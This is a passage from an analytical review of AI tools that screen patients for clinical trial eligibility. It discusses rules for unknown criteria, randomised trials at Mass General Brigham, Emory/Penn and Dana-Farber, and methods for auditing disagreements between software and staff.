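Removing the criteria was fair in a test of reading, because neither the oncologists nor the models could have assessed them from the reports. But it limits what "eligible" means in the results. A patient whom everyone judged eligible for TEDOPaM had met the four remaining inclusion criteria and still had about nine others to meet. The models' sensitivities of 83% to 92% therefore apply to shortened versions of the protocols.

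### One unknown among ten criteria

Suppose a trial has ten criteria, and a woman's record shows that she meets nine. The tenth requires adequate kidney function, but she has had no recent blood test. Suppose also that 90% of patients like her would pass the test. The software could follow any of three rules.

| Rule for an unknown | Verdict on the woman | Result for 100 patients like her |
|---|---|---|
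| Pass | Eligible | All 100 go forward, and 10 fail the test later |
| Reject | Not eligible | The trial loses 90 patients who qualify |
| Refer | Undecided, kidney test missing | Staff arrange 100 tests, and 90 patients qualify |

The software has read the record in the same way each time, and only the rule has changed. If referral is impossible, the choice between passing and rejecting depends on the probability p that the patient meets the criterion, the cost M of missing someone who qualifies, and the cost R of a needless review. Passing is better when:

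p > R / (M + R)

If missing a qualifying patient is 20 times as bad as a needless review, the software should pass along for review anyone with more than about a 5% chance of meeting the criterion. This suits prescreening, where someone will check the patient again. The calculation no longer applies at eligibility confirmation, because the investigator needs the actual result before the patient receives a drug that could damage her kidneys.

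Consent is unknown for every patient at prescreening, so software that referred every unknown criterion would refer everybody. It makes more sense to set aside criteria that nobody can answer until later, and to refer a case when a call or a test could settle the criterion now. The referral should also name the missing item so that the recipient does not have to reread the whole chart.

Researchers have followed different rules for missing information, which makes their results hard to compare. The Nancy study counted it in the patient's favour, whereas the 2018 diabetes benchmark usually treated the criterion as unmet. If a panel passed the 100 patients in the example and the software rejected them, a study would record 100 false exclusions, even though the panel and the software found the same facts in every record.

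### Confusing "no" with "unknown"

Allowing a model to answer "unknown" helps only if it uses the label correctly. *Smart Trial* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with seven open models, all now old, on Reddit posts by 502 people in a colon cancer forum and 799 in a prostate cancer forum. The models judged eight criteria for each cancer. Two annotators with a computer science background set the reference standard, and another with a medical background helped to settle disagreements. Posts contain much less information than medical records, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the models would do in a hospital, but the kinds of error are informative.

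One inclusion criterion required a documented inherited gene variant linked to prostate cancer. A model correctly reasoned that a user's posts gave no information about such a variant, but answered "no" instead of "unknown". In recruitment, "no" would exclude the user, while "unknown" could prompt someone to ask whether the user has had a genetic test.

In another example, a user had written about a father's colon cancer. The model's explanation included the fact that the posts did not mention a diagnosis in the user, but its answer was again "no" where the annotators had put "unknown". Zhou and colleagues call this a wrong conclusion from correct reasoning, but it looks like the same confusion. They found such errors repeatedly and in different models but do not report how often.

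The models also made the opposite mistake, answering "unknown" when the annotators had found an answer. On the prostate cancer posts, Qwen2.5-72B, one of the larger models, recognised 96% of the true unknowns without worked examples. But it found only 15% of the cases where the user met the criterion and 4% of those where the user did not, and 73% of its "unknown" labels were wrong. A screening tool with these error rates would refer nearly everyone.

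Some of these errors may be the annotators' own. A model inferred that a user having chemotherapy for colon cancer was an adult. The annotators had marked the user's age as unknown, but a coordinator would probably have made the same inference. The annotators also seem to have treated the ability to give consent differently in the two forums. They marked it as unknown for most colon cancer users but gave a definite answer for most prostate cancer users, on the grounds that it is easy to assess. One small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, was right about consent for 85% of the colon cancer users and 10% of the prostate cancer users. It may have answered "unknown" for nearly everyone in both forums.

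## Randomised trials and routine use

Comparisons on past records can show how often software and people agree, but a hospital also needs to know whether changing how it screens will help it find and enrol more patients. The best way to find out is to randomly assign patients to different screening methods while a trial is recruiting.

### RECTIFIER in a live heart failure trial

Mass General Brigham ran a randomised trial of RECTIFIER, an AI screening tool. Its researchers had already tested the tool's accuracy on past records from COPILOT-HF, a trial of remote heart failure care. According to the ClinicalTrials.Veeva registry entry, *Manual Versus AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Screening Using Large-Language Models (MAPS-LLM)*, a database query first listed patients who might qualify, and the researchers then randomised them to manual or AI-assisted review.

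In the manual arm, study staff read the charts and decided who was eligible. In the AI-assisted arm, RECTIFIER assessed the clinical notes and other parts of the record, and staff then briefly reviewed the charts of the patients it had passed. Patient navigators called the eligible patients in both arms, and according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds*, they did not know which method had selected each patient. The arm sizes below come from Becker's Hospital Review's *Mass General Brigham tool streamlines heart trial enrollment*.

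| | AI-assisted review | Manual review |
|---|---|---|
| Patients randomised | 2,242 | 2,234 |
| Found eligible | 458 (20.4%) | 284 (12.7%) |
| Enrolled | 35 (1.6%) | 19 (0.9%) |
| Enrolled, as a share of those found eligible | 7.6% | 6.7% |

The primary outcome was the time to determine that a patient was eligible. HealthDay's *AI-Assisted Screening Tool Speeds Trial Eligibility Determination* (2025) gives a hazard ratio of 1.78, which roughly means the AI-assisted arm identified eligible patients at 1.8 times the rate of the manual arm.

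Both arms had the same fixed period for screening, so an eligible patient in the manual arm could be absent from the 284 because staff wrongly rejected the chart or because they never got to it. Randomisation makes the arms similar, so if all 458 patients in the AI-assisted arm really qualified, about 456 in the manual arm should have qualified too. In that case, staff in the manual arm wrongly rejected or never reached at least 170 eligible patients. A hospital struggling to fill a trial loses patients either way, but only the wrong rejections are disagreements about eligibility, and the totals do not separate the two.

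The enrolment result is promising but imprecise. The enrolment ratio between the AI-assisted and manual arms was 1.8, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.05 to 3.2. On a simple test, the difference would have lost statistical significance if two fewer patients had enrolled in the AI-assisted arm. Ozan Unlu, the lead author, said that AI could almost halve the time a trial needs to complete enrolment. This matches the central estimate, but at the lower end of the interval the saving would be only about 5%. The saving also depends on the supply of patients lasting. If the software mainly works through a fixed list faster, its lead would shrink once staff had read the rest of the charts.

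Patients found eligible were about equally likely to enrol in both arms, so there is no sign that the additional patients were worse candidates. This is weak evidence about the software's accuracy, because more than nine in ten patients found eligible in each arm did not enrol, and many of them may have declined. The researchers also found no significant differences in race, gender or ethnicity between the patients enrolled through the two methods, but with 54 enrolments they could have detected only a very large difference.

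Eligibility for this trial depended heavily on current medication. The registry entry excludes patients with a weakly pumping heart who already take, or cannot tolerate, four kinds of heart failure drug at half the target dose or more. It excludes other patients who already take, or cannot tolerate, an SGLT2 inhibitor, which is one of the four. To apply these rules, a reviewer needs current doses and a record of side effects, but medication lists are often wrong about both. The totals combine all the criteria, so they cannot show whether staff and software disagreed about drugs. If the initial query relied on an outdated list, it could also have removed suitable patients before randomisation, and neither arm could have recovered them.

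The hospital developed the tool it was testing. Unlu and the two senior authors, Samuel Aronson and Alexander Blood, disclosed recently acquired equity in a company called AIwithCare. The hospital's Accelerator for Clinical Transformation, where Blood is associate director and Aronson is a senior director, funded the study. Blinding the navigators gives the enrolment figures some protection from these interests, but it doesn't protect the eligibility figures, because the staff who determined eligibility knew which method they were using.

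### The charts that staff did not open

The trial tested RECTIFIER and staff review as a combined workflow, which found 458 eligible patients among the 2,242 in its arm. Staff reviewed only the charts the software had passed, so the other 1,784 patients included everyone it had rejected. The trial's results would be the same whether 470 patients in the arm truly qualified, in which case the workflow missed 12 and had a sensitivity of 97%, or 700 did, in which case it missed 242 and had a sensitivity of 65%.

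Epidemiologists call the resulting distortion verification bias. Researchers can correct for it if someone reads a sample of the rejected charts. In San Antonio, Syed and colleagues could count the software's two false exclusions because their reviewers had read the records of all 149 patients, including those the software rejected.

False inclusions are a smaller concern, but a reviewer who has only a few minutes for a chart and knows the software has passed it may not look hard for a reason to reject the patient. As in the accuracy study, the comparison was with study staff, not with an investigator seeing the patient in person.

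Blood told JAMA, as quoted in the health magazine POZ, that the model's tuning did not make RECTIFIER specific to heart failure. That may be true of the model, but the researchers had refined RECTIFIER's questions on several hundred heart failure patients before the accuracy study, and a cancer trial would need new questions. Someone would have to test those before relying on the answers, especially for complicated criteria such as the number of earlier treatments.

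### Research staff with and without software

A second randomised study, published in 2026, tested closer collaboration between software and people, who were again research staff. Researchers at Emory University and the University of Pennsylvania used hundreds of cancer patients' past records to compare staff working alone, software working alone, and staff working with the software. Because the records were old, nobody enrolled in a trial as a result.

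Parikh, an oncologist at Emory's Winship Cancer Institute and one of the study's two first authors, reports in *How Human-AI Teams Can Transform Clinical Trial Eligibility* that staff were right 76% of the time with the software and 71% without it. For biomarkers, the molecular features of a tumour that many cancer trials require, accuracy rose from 81% to 91%, which cut errors by about half. Staff were also more accurate with the software on tumour stage, but less accurate on ECOG performance status.

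Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials* adds that the software alone was less accurate than the staff alone. A less accurate tool can still improve the work of more accurate people if it makes different mistakes from theirs.

Suppose staff and software each make 100 judgements on one criterion. Staff alone would get 80 right and the software 70, and both would be right on the same 60. That leaves 20 judgements that only the staff would get right and 10 that only the software would. When staff see the software's answers, they adopt some of its 10 useful corrections and are talked out of some of their own 20 correct answers:

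change in accuracy = s × y − h × x

Here s is the share of judgements that only the software would get right, and y is the share of those cases in which staff accept its answer. The share that only staff would get right is h, and x is the share of those cases in which they abandon their correct answer. As an invented example, take 100 judgements in which the software alone would be right in 10 and staff alone would be right in 20. If staff accept 8 of the software's 10 correct answers and abandon 3 of their own 20, accuracy rises by five percentage points. If they accept only 4 and abandon 6, it falls by two. The formula covers both of the problems that Parikh describes.

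The first is automation bias, which raises x. Where the software was badly wrong, staff who used it did worse than staff who did not. The second, which Parikh calls confirmation bias, lowers y. Where the software was right but staff were sceptical, the two together did worse than the software alone. Some of this scepticism may have been reasonable caution, since staff could not know in advance which outputs were right. General advice to trust the software more would probably raise both x and y, helping with biomarkers but doing further harm with performance status.

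Following wrong outputs seems to explain the worse results for performance status better than unreliable scores do. Oncologists often disagree about these scores, but that does not sufficiently explain the results, because random errors in the answers treated as correct would tend to hide a difference between the groups, not create one.

The automation bias that Parikh describes is another reason to doubt the near-perfect agreement on favourable verdicts in the Inato study. His overall result differs from that of Fang and colleagues, who tested TrialGPT 2.0 and found that it made almost no difference, perhaps because the clinicians already scored 94% without it.

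### Where the time went

The software did not save time at Emory and Penn, where staff took about 37 minutes per chart with or without it. Parikh thinks they spent less time looking for information and more time checking the software's work, and that this may have protected them from relying on it too much.

In the RECTIFIER trial, by contrast, staff briefly reviewed the charts that the software had passed and did not open the rest. Much of the gain in speed must have come from reading less. A hospital may not be able to combine the speed of this heart failure trial with the careful checking of the cancer study. TrialGPT cut screening time by 42.6% in a user study, but Wójcik and colleagues note that nobody has yet shown that such savings carry over to ordinary work at trial sites.

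Winship's account includes an optimistic projection that the better accuracy could lead to 10 to 20 more patients being screened each week at a busy cancer centre, and at least one more patient a day being offered a trial. Reviews took the same time, so staff could not screen more charts, and the additional patients would have to come from corrected errors. Some of those corrections would instead remove patients who had been wrongly included.

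Mendel.ai funded the study, and Parikh thanks the company for its support. Winship says the funder had no role in the study's design or in collecting, analysing or interpreting the data. The study did report unfavourable results on time and performance status, which a company would not choose to advertise.

### A developer's study of 3,804 cancer patients

Another large study of software in routine cancer care comes from the company that sells it. Massive Bio (2026) announced results for 3,804 patients with metastatic or progressing cancer whose records its system screened in 2024. Two of the company's co-founders, Arturo Loaiza-Bonilla and Selin Kurnaz, are authors. In a conference abstract on the study, *Transforming oncology clinical trial matching through multi-agent AI*, Loaiza-Bonilla disclosed a leadership role and stock in the company.

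The system's language models extract facts from the record and convert them to standard terms. A knowledge graph, a structured map of cancer concepts and eligibility rules, then applies the protocol's logic. Two oncologists set the reference standard, with a kappa of 0.92. Sensitivity and specificity were both about 0.84, so the system missed about one in six eligible patient-trial pairs and passed about one in six ineligible ones.

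CancerNetwork's *Closing the Trial Access Gap* (2026), a commentary on the study, lists what caused the errors. The examples in the table are invented.

| Source of error | Share of errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal reasoning | 32% | A letter says that chemotherapy ended "in the spring", and the protocol requires a four-week washout |
| Missing structured data | 28% | A note implies normal kidney function, but the laboratory field is empty |
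| Ambiguity and negation | 18% | The system reads "progression not excluded" as "no progression" |
| Scanning errors | 12% | A creatinine of 1.0 on a faxed report becomes 10 |
| Terms that do not match the knowledge graph | 10% | The system does not link a brand name to its drug class |

Temporal reasoning came first on the list, which fits the difficulty of dating treatments and measuring washout periods. But the list classifies errors by cause rather than by criterion, so it does not show how often the system misjudged earlier treatment or a current drug. The categories also overlap, since an undated last dose could count as either a temporal reasoning error or missing data. According to the commentary, missing structured data often led to false negatives, because oncologists could infer from the notes that a patient met a criterion even when this was not explicit in the record.

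This weakness probably affects some patients more than others. The largest F1 gap between demographic groups was about seven points, between white and Black patients, and CancerNetwork attributes it mainly to fragmented care histories and missing data. The system flags incomplete records instead of inferring eligibility. That is sensible for each individual patient, but it disadvantages people whose records are scattered across hospitals unless somebody follows up the flags.

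The headline figures are hard to reconcile. With sensitivity and specificity at 0.84, an F1 score of 0.82 implies that about 43% of patient-trial pairs were eligible, but oncologists confirmed 17,912 matches among the 23,912 pairs the system screened, or 75%. The researchers may have averaged separate F1 scores for eligible and ineligible pairs, which would give about 0.81, close to the published value. Otherwise, the two sets of figures must describe different groups of pairs.

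CancerNetwork attributes most of the system's advantage to the knowledge graph and the division of work between several models. The experiments give this only limited support. F1 fell from 0.82 to 0.79 without the graph and to 0.78 without the division of work, while GPT-4 scored 0.47 with a plain prompt and 0.67 with one that had it reason in steps. Either each part largely makes up for the loss of the other, or something else, such as the models' training on cancer records, accounts for much of the gap with GPT-4. GPT-4 was also an old model by the time the study appeared, so the comparison does not show that the system would beat a current one.

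Median screening time fell from about 120 minutes per patient to 30, including both automated processing and a clinician's check. The study did not randomise patients to a manual method, so this is weaker evidence on time than the Emory and Penn comparison. The starting figure matches the manual estimate from San Antonio, since each patient had about six candidate trials and 120 minutes is therefore roughly 20 minutes per trial. Keeping the knowledge graph up to date also took about 20 hours of a curator's time and four hours of an oncologist's time each month.

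The study did not measure enrolment, and its 17,912 confirmed matches are a poor guide to how many people the system might bring into trials. There were nearly five matches per patient, and a patient would normally join only one treatment trial at a time.

### Emails to oncologists at Dana-Farber

The best evidence on enrolment in cancer trials is negative. In *Clinical Trial Notifications Triggered by Artificial Intelligence–Detected Cancer Progression*, Mazor, Farhat and colleagues (2025) randomised 20,707 patients at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston, all with solid tumours that the institute had already sequenced. One model checked new scan reports for signs that the cancer was growing, and another predicted whether the patient would start a new drug treatment within 30 days. When both gave a positive result, oncologists in the intervention group received an email listing trials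 that matched the tumour's genetic changes.

Over about 17 months, 2.20% of patients in the intervention group enrolled in a treatment trial, compared with 2.03% of controls, a difference of 0.18 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.25 to 0.58). The emails concerned only 1,102 of the 13,802 patients in the intervention group, so most could not have benefited. Among the 2,127 patients in both groups whom the models flagged at least once, 18.05% enrolled with emails and 18.50% without. The confidence interval for this difference runs from four points lower with emails to three points higher, so the trial does not rule out a modest benefit for these patients.

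One secondary result was more favourable. Among patients who started a new treatment, 27.5% of the intervention group consented to a trial, compared with 23.3% of controls (p = 0.04). But the researchers tested many outcomes without adjusting for this, and enrolment among the same patients did not differ significantly. They registered the trial only afterwards, at the journal's request. The institute was testing its own software, though a null result gives little reason to suspect that this influenced the findings.

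For half of the intervention group, a research assistant checked the record before an email went out. He rejected 269 of 1,158 proposed emails (23%) for one or more reasons agreed in advance.

| Reason for rejection | Emails |
|---|---|
| Uncontrolled brain metastases | 96 |
| No measurable disease | 76 |
| False positive by the AI model | 46 |
| New treatment already started | 30 |
| ECOG performance status above 2 | 15 |
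| In hospice care | 11 |
| More than one primary cancer | 3 |

The models made a mistake at their own task in only 46 of these emails, or 4% of all those checked. Most of the others involved facts the models were not asked to assess, such as brain metastases. A correct match can quickly become outdated, as it did for the 30 patients who had already started treatment. The emails went out two to three days after the scan because the institute's data took that long to reach the software.

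The treating oncologists also responded to some of the emails, and in 44 of 254 responses they disagreed that it was reasonable to consider new treatment. The researchers reviewed those 44 cases and found only one clear false positive. In 27, the scan showed slow, mixed or doubtful progression, and the oncologist apparently preferred to wait. The oncologist's and the software's readings of these scans may both have been correct, and the disagreement was about when to act. Only 12% of emails received a response, so the survey is a poor guide to how often such disagreements occur.

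The manual check did not detectably change enrolment or how often oncologists agreed with the emails. It may well have spared some oncologists a pointless email, but other obstacles evidently still limited enrolment.

### After a patient matches

*Clinical Trial Notifications Triggered by Artificial Intelligence-Detected Cancer Progression* (Rethinking Clinical Trials, 2025) summarises a talk by Kenneth Kehl, the trial's senior author, and describes an earlier nine-month pilot. Nurses found that most of the patients flagged by the software were ineligible. Most of the eligible patients chose not to pursue a referral, and six enrolled. Kehl's team had considered training a model to predict enrolment directly, but worried that it would learn to favour the kinds of patients who are already offered trials.

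Yaacov, Levi and Peled (*From matching to facilitation*, 2026) take the Dana-Farber result as a sign that accurate matching is no longer the main constraint. They recruit patients at a cancer centre in Jerusalem, and one of them builds matching software. They point out that a consent discussion typically takes 60 to 90 minutes, while a clinic appointment lasts 15 to 20. Patients may also decline because of travel, exhausted carers or a fear of randomisation.

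These obstacles are real, but they make the trial look like stronger support for the argument than it is. The emails matched patients only on genetics and signs that their treatment was failing, rather than on the whole protocol. When the researchers assessed the prediction of new treatment on its own, only 35% of the reports it flagged were followed by a new treatment plan within 30 days. An email based on every criterion might have done better. The trial does show that alerts of this kind had little effect on enrolment at a centre where many oncologists probably already knew the relevant trials.

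In *Why AI-Based Clinical Trial Matching Has Yet to Solve the Problem* (2026), an essay for ASCO AI in Oncology, Charles Jiang, an oncologist at UT Southwestern, writes that after an alert, the oncologist still has to find out about washout periods, required biopsies and whom to call, and that this time is usually unpaid in community practice. His essay is opinion without data, but it may explain why the heart failure trial and the cancer trial had different results.

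Mass General Brigham sent the software's output to staff recruiting for a single heart failure trial, and navigators then telephoned the patients. Dana-Farber sent it to oncologists with full clinics, who had to decide whether to act on it. The heart failure trial also offered remote care, which is probably easier to accept than an experimental cancer drug. Chart review may therefore have been the bottleneck at Mass General Brigham but not at Dana-Farber, though two trials are too few to confirm this.

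### Software already in use

Several hospitals have adopted automated screening without waiting for better evidence. In January 2026, Mount Sinai in New York introduced PRISM, a matching system built by the company Triomics, across its hospitals. Becker's Hospital Review reported that Mount Sinai planned to measure the effect on enrolment and publish the results. The launch announcement described better access to trials as an aim, so it is not evidence that the software achieves it.

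Early reports from elsewhere usually count successes. Dana-Farber credits MatchMiner, its genetic matching tool, with supporting over 400 enrolments, but some of those patients would surely have joined a trial without it. Bronchud's *Early Data from ESMOAI2025 on Patients Selection in Clinical Oncology Trials* describes a test of a commercial system, MedgicalAI, on 108 patients referred to a unit for early-phase drug trials. Clinical experts confirmed 41 of its 47 matches, or 87%. The disagreements arose mainly because a trial had no free places or the referral lacked information. A lack of places doesn't affect whether a patient is eligible, so a study that counts full trials as software errors will understate how accurately the software assesses eligibility.

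Company claims deserve more caution. Wilbrand and Hillen state in *Why AI-powered trial matching alone will not fix oncology trial recruitment* that trial inclusion at a German breast cancer centre rose from 16% to 33% after the centre adopted a matching platform. Both work for Reesi, which sells such a service, and their source is a manuscript that had not yet been published. The rise could also have come from newly opened trials or from staff paying more attention to recruitment when a new system arrives.

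Dana-Farber has registered a larger randomised trial of a newer tool, MatchMiner-AI, which covers patients without genetic sequencing and all of the institute's treatment trials. Under the design in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *ACTIVATE*, oncologists can use the tool's website for patients in both groups, but they receive emails with a ranked list of trials only for patients in the intervention group. The trial should show whether emails based on more complete matching work better than leaving oncologists to look trials up themselves, but it will not show whether the matching itself raises enrolment, because both groups will have it.

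## How to analyse the errors

Most of the emails that the research assistant at Dana-Farber stopped contained no mistake by the models. A hospital that compares its software's decisions with those of its staff will get a similar list of disagreements. It then has to work out which are errors, whether the software or the staff made them, and how much each one matters.

### Fixing the date and the versions

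The software and the human reviewers should work from the record as it stood on one cut-off date. Otherwise, differences caused by new documents can be counted as errors. Suppose software screens the man with pancreatic cancer on 1 June and passes him, and a coordinator reads his chart on 8 June and rejects him. If the letter that mentions his antifungal was dated 28 May but staff scanned it into the record on 4 June, both were right at the time. The cut-off should therefore apply to the date a document entered the record, not the date written on it. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), which tested software on questions about patients with a blood cancer, applied one cut-off rule to its two annotators and to the senior haematologist who settled their disagreements.

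When software is tested on past records, a cut-off date also keeps it from seeing whether the patient enrolled. The chart of a patient who joined the trial will contain a consent form and a note about the first dose, and software that reads them can infer that the patient was judged eligible, with little need to assess the criteria.

The protocol version matters because sponsors amend protocols while trials are running. If an amendment shortens a washout from 28 days to 21, the correct answer changes for a patient who is 24 days past the last dose. Patel and colleagues used full versioned protocols when they tested TRIAGE, a screening system for cancer trials, against research coordinators.

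The software version includes the model, the prompt, the search settings, the pass mark and any drug database, since changing any of these can change a verdict. Language models can also give different answers to the same question, which Ghosh and colleagues list among the obstacles to using them for recruitment. It is worth running part of the sample twice to see how often this happens.

### Settling each disagreement

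Comparing only the overall verdicts would hide many errors. Suppose a coordinator rejects a patient because he takes an antifungal, while the software misses the antifungal but miscalculates his washout period and rejects him for that. The verdicts match, but the software has made two mistakes, which comparing each criterion would reveal. Long criteria are worth splitting into their separate conditions first, because *AI-Driven Patient Screening for Clinical Trials in Pancreatic Cancer* found more disagreement on longer criteria, and a single label does not show which condition caused the disagreement.

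Two reviewers who took no part in the first reading should then examine each disagreement, and a third should break ties. They should see the criterion, the whole record up to the cut-off date, and the two answers in random order, but should not be told which answer came from the software.

Reviewers should not see the software's explanation at this stage. Callies and colleagues cite a study by Wornow and others in which clinicians found the model's explanation coherent for 97% of its correct decisions and 75% of its incorrect ones. At those rates, a reviewer who gives an answer a 50% chance of being right should raise that to only about 56% after reading a coherent explanation. The explanation would probably persuade people far more than that.

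It is easy to blind reviewers only partly. *Large Language Models for Distress Rating in Korean Psycho-Oncology Interviews* compared models' ratings of patients' distress with clinicians' ratings. The psychiatrist who reviewed the mismatches did not know which model had produced a rating, but saw both ratings and the model's explanation, and so could presumably tell which rating was the clinician's. A second, independent review of 150 mismatches agreed well with the first (kappa 0.82) on whether each was a definite error or an ambiguous case, which offers some reassurance about that classification.

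Reviewers need more than two verdicts to choose from.

| Verdict | When it applies | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Software right | The record supports only the software's answer | The coordinator overlooked an antifungal on the medication list |
| Human right | The record supports only the person's answer | The software counted chemotherapy that a doctor had planned but never gave |
| Both defensible | The facts are clear, but the criterion allows two readings | The protocol excludes "significant" heart disease, and the patient has mild angina |
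| Record insufficient | Both gave a definite answer, and the record supports neither | The protocol requires a 28-day washout, and a letter dates the last dose only to "April" |

If one side answered "unknown" and the record does not settle the question, that side was right. Occasionally both sides are wrong, for instance when the software marks a criterion as met, the coordinator marks it as unknown, and the record shows it is not met. Those cases need their own entry.

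The last two verdicts in the table are common, at least in related tasks. *Harnessing large language models for reliable automatic Charlson Comorbidity Index scoring* tested models on a standard score for a patient's long-term illnesses. GPT-OSS-120B, working without written guidelines, disagreed with the human consensus on 55 of 200 patients. On review, the humans were judged right in 27 of those cases and the model in 10, while the other 18 had no definite answer. For GPT-5 under the same conditions, 12 of 51 disagreements had no definite answer. Reviewers forced to choose a side would have been guessing in about a quarter to a third of the disagreements.

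If some disagreements remain unsettled, the result should be a range. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human consensus on 72.5% of patients. Counting the 10 disagreements resolved in its favour raises that to 77.5%, and counting all 18 unsettled cases as correct would raise it to 86.5%.

People can differ just as much over how strictly to apply a definition. In *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), two oncologists labelled 50 cases from a test of software for molecular tumour boards, where specialists choose treatment based on a tumour's genetics. One matched the reference on all 50 and the other on 34. Missing clinical information accounted for 7 of the 16 differences, and the study suggests that the second oncologist may have followed preferred clinical practice rather than the written definitions. Software that gave the second oncologist's answers would have an accuracy of 68%, and few people would attribute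 that score to clinical experience.

Dropping unsettled cases gives a cleaner score but discards the records that a coordinator would have to follow up. The myeloma study did this by removing every question on which the senior haematologist also abstained.

In the TRIAGE study, a structured second review also resolved 10 of 25 disagreements between the coordinators and the software in the software's favour. Raw agreement across 1,770 criterion-level judgements rose from 93.1% to 94.2% after the review. The increase equals about 19 judgements, more than 10, so some of the 25 disagreements may have covered several criteria each.

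Reviewing only disagreements can raise the software's score but never lower it, as the Mayo Clinic study of Watson showed. Reviewers should therefore also get a random sample of the judgements on which software and staff agreed, mixed in with the disagreements so that they cannot tell which is which.

### Assigning a cause

After the verdict, the reviewers can open the explanation, check which passages the software was given, and decide what went wrong.

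*Matching patients to clinical trials with large language models* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt at this, an expert review of the original TrialGPT. Three physicians assessed GPT-4's answers on 1,015 patient-criterion pairs from 53 synthetic patients. The patients' notes came from a collection in which the average note is about 89 words long. GPT-4 was right on 87.3% of the pairs. The physicians individually scored between 88.7% and 90.0% against a consensus that their own labels helped form.

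Jin and colleagues classified 26 errors. Eight were failures of reasoning, in which the model answered "not enough information" although a reader could infer the answer. Seven came from overlapping label definitions, four from a lack of medical knowledge, and seven fitted no category. An accuracy of 87.3% on 1,015 pairs means about 129 labels were wrong, so the classification covers only about a fifth of them. That fifth is probably not a random sample. The physicians rated 2.56% of the explanations as incorrect, which is also 26, so the review seems to have covered the cases with bad explanations. At least 103 wrong labels came with an explanation that the physicians considered correct or partly correct, and the published shares don't cover those.

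Many of the 103 errors may have been harmless. On exclusion criteria, GPT-4 often mixed up the labels "not excluded", "not enough information" and "not applicable", none of which rules a patient out. It correctly labelled every case in which an exclusion applied.

Ghosh and colleagues organise errors by where they arise. In an information isolation error, the model misses or misreads something in the text, such as a drug, a measurement, a date or a "no". Reasoning errors include failing to draw a conclusion that an expert would draw, contradicting what the record states, and deciding before the necessary information exists. In an inconsistency error, the explanation and the answer do not match. A correct answer can also rest on a wrong explanation, which reviewers will notice only if they examine some correct answers too.

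This scheme covers only the model's own mistakes. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) deals with software that selects papers for literature reviews, but patient screening also needs two of its categories, human error and wrongly combined criteria. Human errors can be very simple. When Kern had five people classify 30 short synthetic cases, two of the five passed an 83-year-old although the upper age limit was 80. Errors can also arise when criteria are converted into database queries, where Wójcik and colleagues report invented content and wrong mappings.

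A very fine classification would not be reliable. In *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026), three physicians independently assessed 79 of a model's answers to questions about patient records and agreed only moderately (kappa 0.57). An automated judge, GPT-4o-mini, matched their majority view on 96% of the answers, but only 73% for hallucinations (invented facts). A reviewer who sees only an excerpt of the record can't easily tell whether the model invented a fact or found it elsewhere and reasoned badly. The table below therefore merges some published categories. For example, it combines missing knowledge and faulty reasoning because, as Ghosh and colleagues point out, the first often leads to the second.

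| Cause | Example | Where it appears | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing from the record | Chemotherapy at another hospital | Haddad and colleagues; CancerNetwork | Request the records or ask the patient |
| Not found by the search | The system retrieves five copies of an old paragraph and not the latest letter | Beattie and colleagues | Better search |
| Misread text | "Progression not excluded" becomes "no progression" | Ghosh and colleagues; CancerNetwork | Better model or better scans |
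| Wrong inference or missing knowledge | The model does not connect Keytruda with PD-1 blockers | Jin and colleagues; Ghosh and colleagues | Better model or a drug database |
| Decision without evidence | "No" for a genetic variant that nobody has tested for | Ghosh and colleagues | An "unknown" label, with examples of its use |
| Answer contradicts explanation | The explanation finds no information, and the answer is "no" | Ghosh and colleagues; Zhou and colleagues | An automatic check that the two match |
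| Unclear criterion or label | "Not applicable" overlaps with "not enough information" | Jin and colleagues | A ruling from the sponsor or clearer labels |
| Criterion converted wrongly | The query uses the first dose where the protocol specifies the last | Wójcik and colleagues | A person checks the query |
| Criteria combined wrongly | Every label is right, but the total falls below the pass mark | *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* | A different rule or pass mark |
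| Human error | A reviewer overlooks the age limit | Haddad and colleagues; Kern | Correct the reference standard |

An error can have several causes, so reviewers should record the earliest one that would have been enough to produce it. For example, if the search missed the sentence about the antifungal, they should record a search error, regardless of how the model would have interpreted that sentence.

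The analysis should also record whether each error favours false inclusion or false exclusion, and what its consequence is. The consequence depends first on whether the error changed the overall judgement of the patient's eligibility, and many errors do not.

### Small errors across many criteria

Suppose software judges each criterion correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent. For a trial with 20 criteria, the chance that it makes no error on a given patient is:

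0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

About a third of patients therefore have at least one wrong label. To bring that down to one in 20, the software would need to be 99.7% accurate on each criterion.

Under the strict combination rule, the software therefore wrongly excludes 33% of eligible patients. It wrongly includes a patient who fails exactly one criterion only if it makes an error on that criterion and none on the other 19, which has a probability of 0.02 × 0.98¹⁹, or about 1.4%.

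With 200 patients, of whom 20 qualify and the other 180 each fail one criterion, the software would wrongly reject about seven of the eligible patients and wrongly pass two or three of the others. Its patient-level accuracy would be about 95%, even though it would miss about a third of the eligible patients.

At the same criterion-level accuracy, more patients can be free of errors when the errors cluster in a few patients. A hundred patients with 20 criteria each give 2,000 judgements, so an accuracy of 98% means 40 errors. If those errors all fall on ten patients with poor records, four to each, then 90% of patients have no error, compared with about 67% if errors were independent. An audit should count the patients without an error, because that number can't be calculated from criterion-level accuracy alone.

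A looser rule for combining the labels can recover some of the lost patients. Morrison and colleagues note that requiring a perfect match often excludes people who might still be eligible, and cite a study by Gupta and others in which giving more weight to the important criteria improved the verdicts on patients. However, with a weighted total, a good fit on everything else can outweigh a safety exclusion that should be decisive.

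### When few patients are eligible

The San Antonio study, in which 11 of 149 patients were eligible, shows how little accuracy means for a rare outcome.

| | Accuracy | Eligible patients found |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 144 of 149 (96.6%) | 9 of 11 |
| Rejecting everyone | 138 of 149 (92.6%) | 0 of 11 |

The accuracy of a useful tool differs by only four percentage points from that of a tool that rejects every patient. (Syed and colleagues give the software's accuracy as 96.7%, apparently a rounding error.) If only 1% of patients were eligible, a tool that found all of them but wrongly included a few others could easily have lower accuracy than one that rejected everyone.

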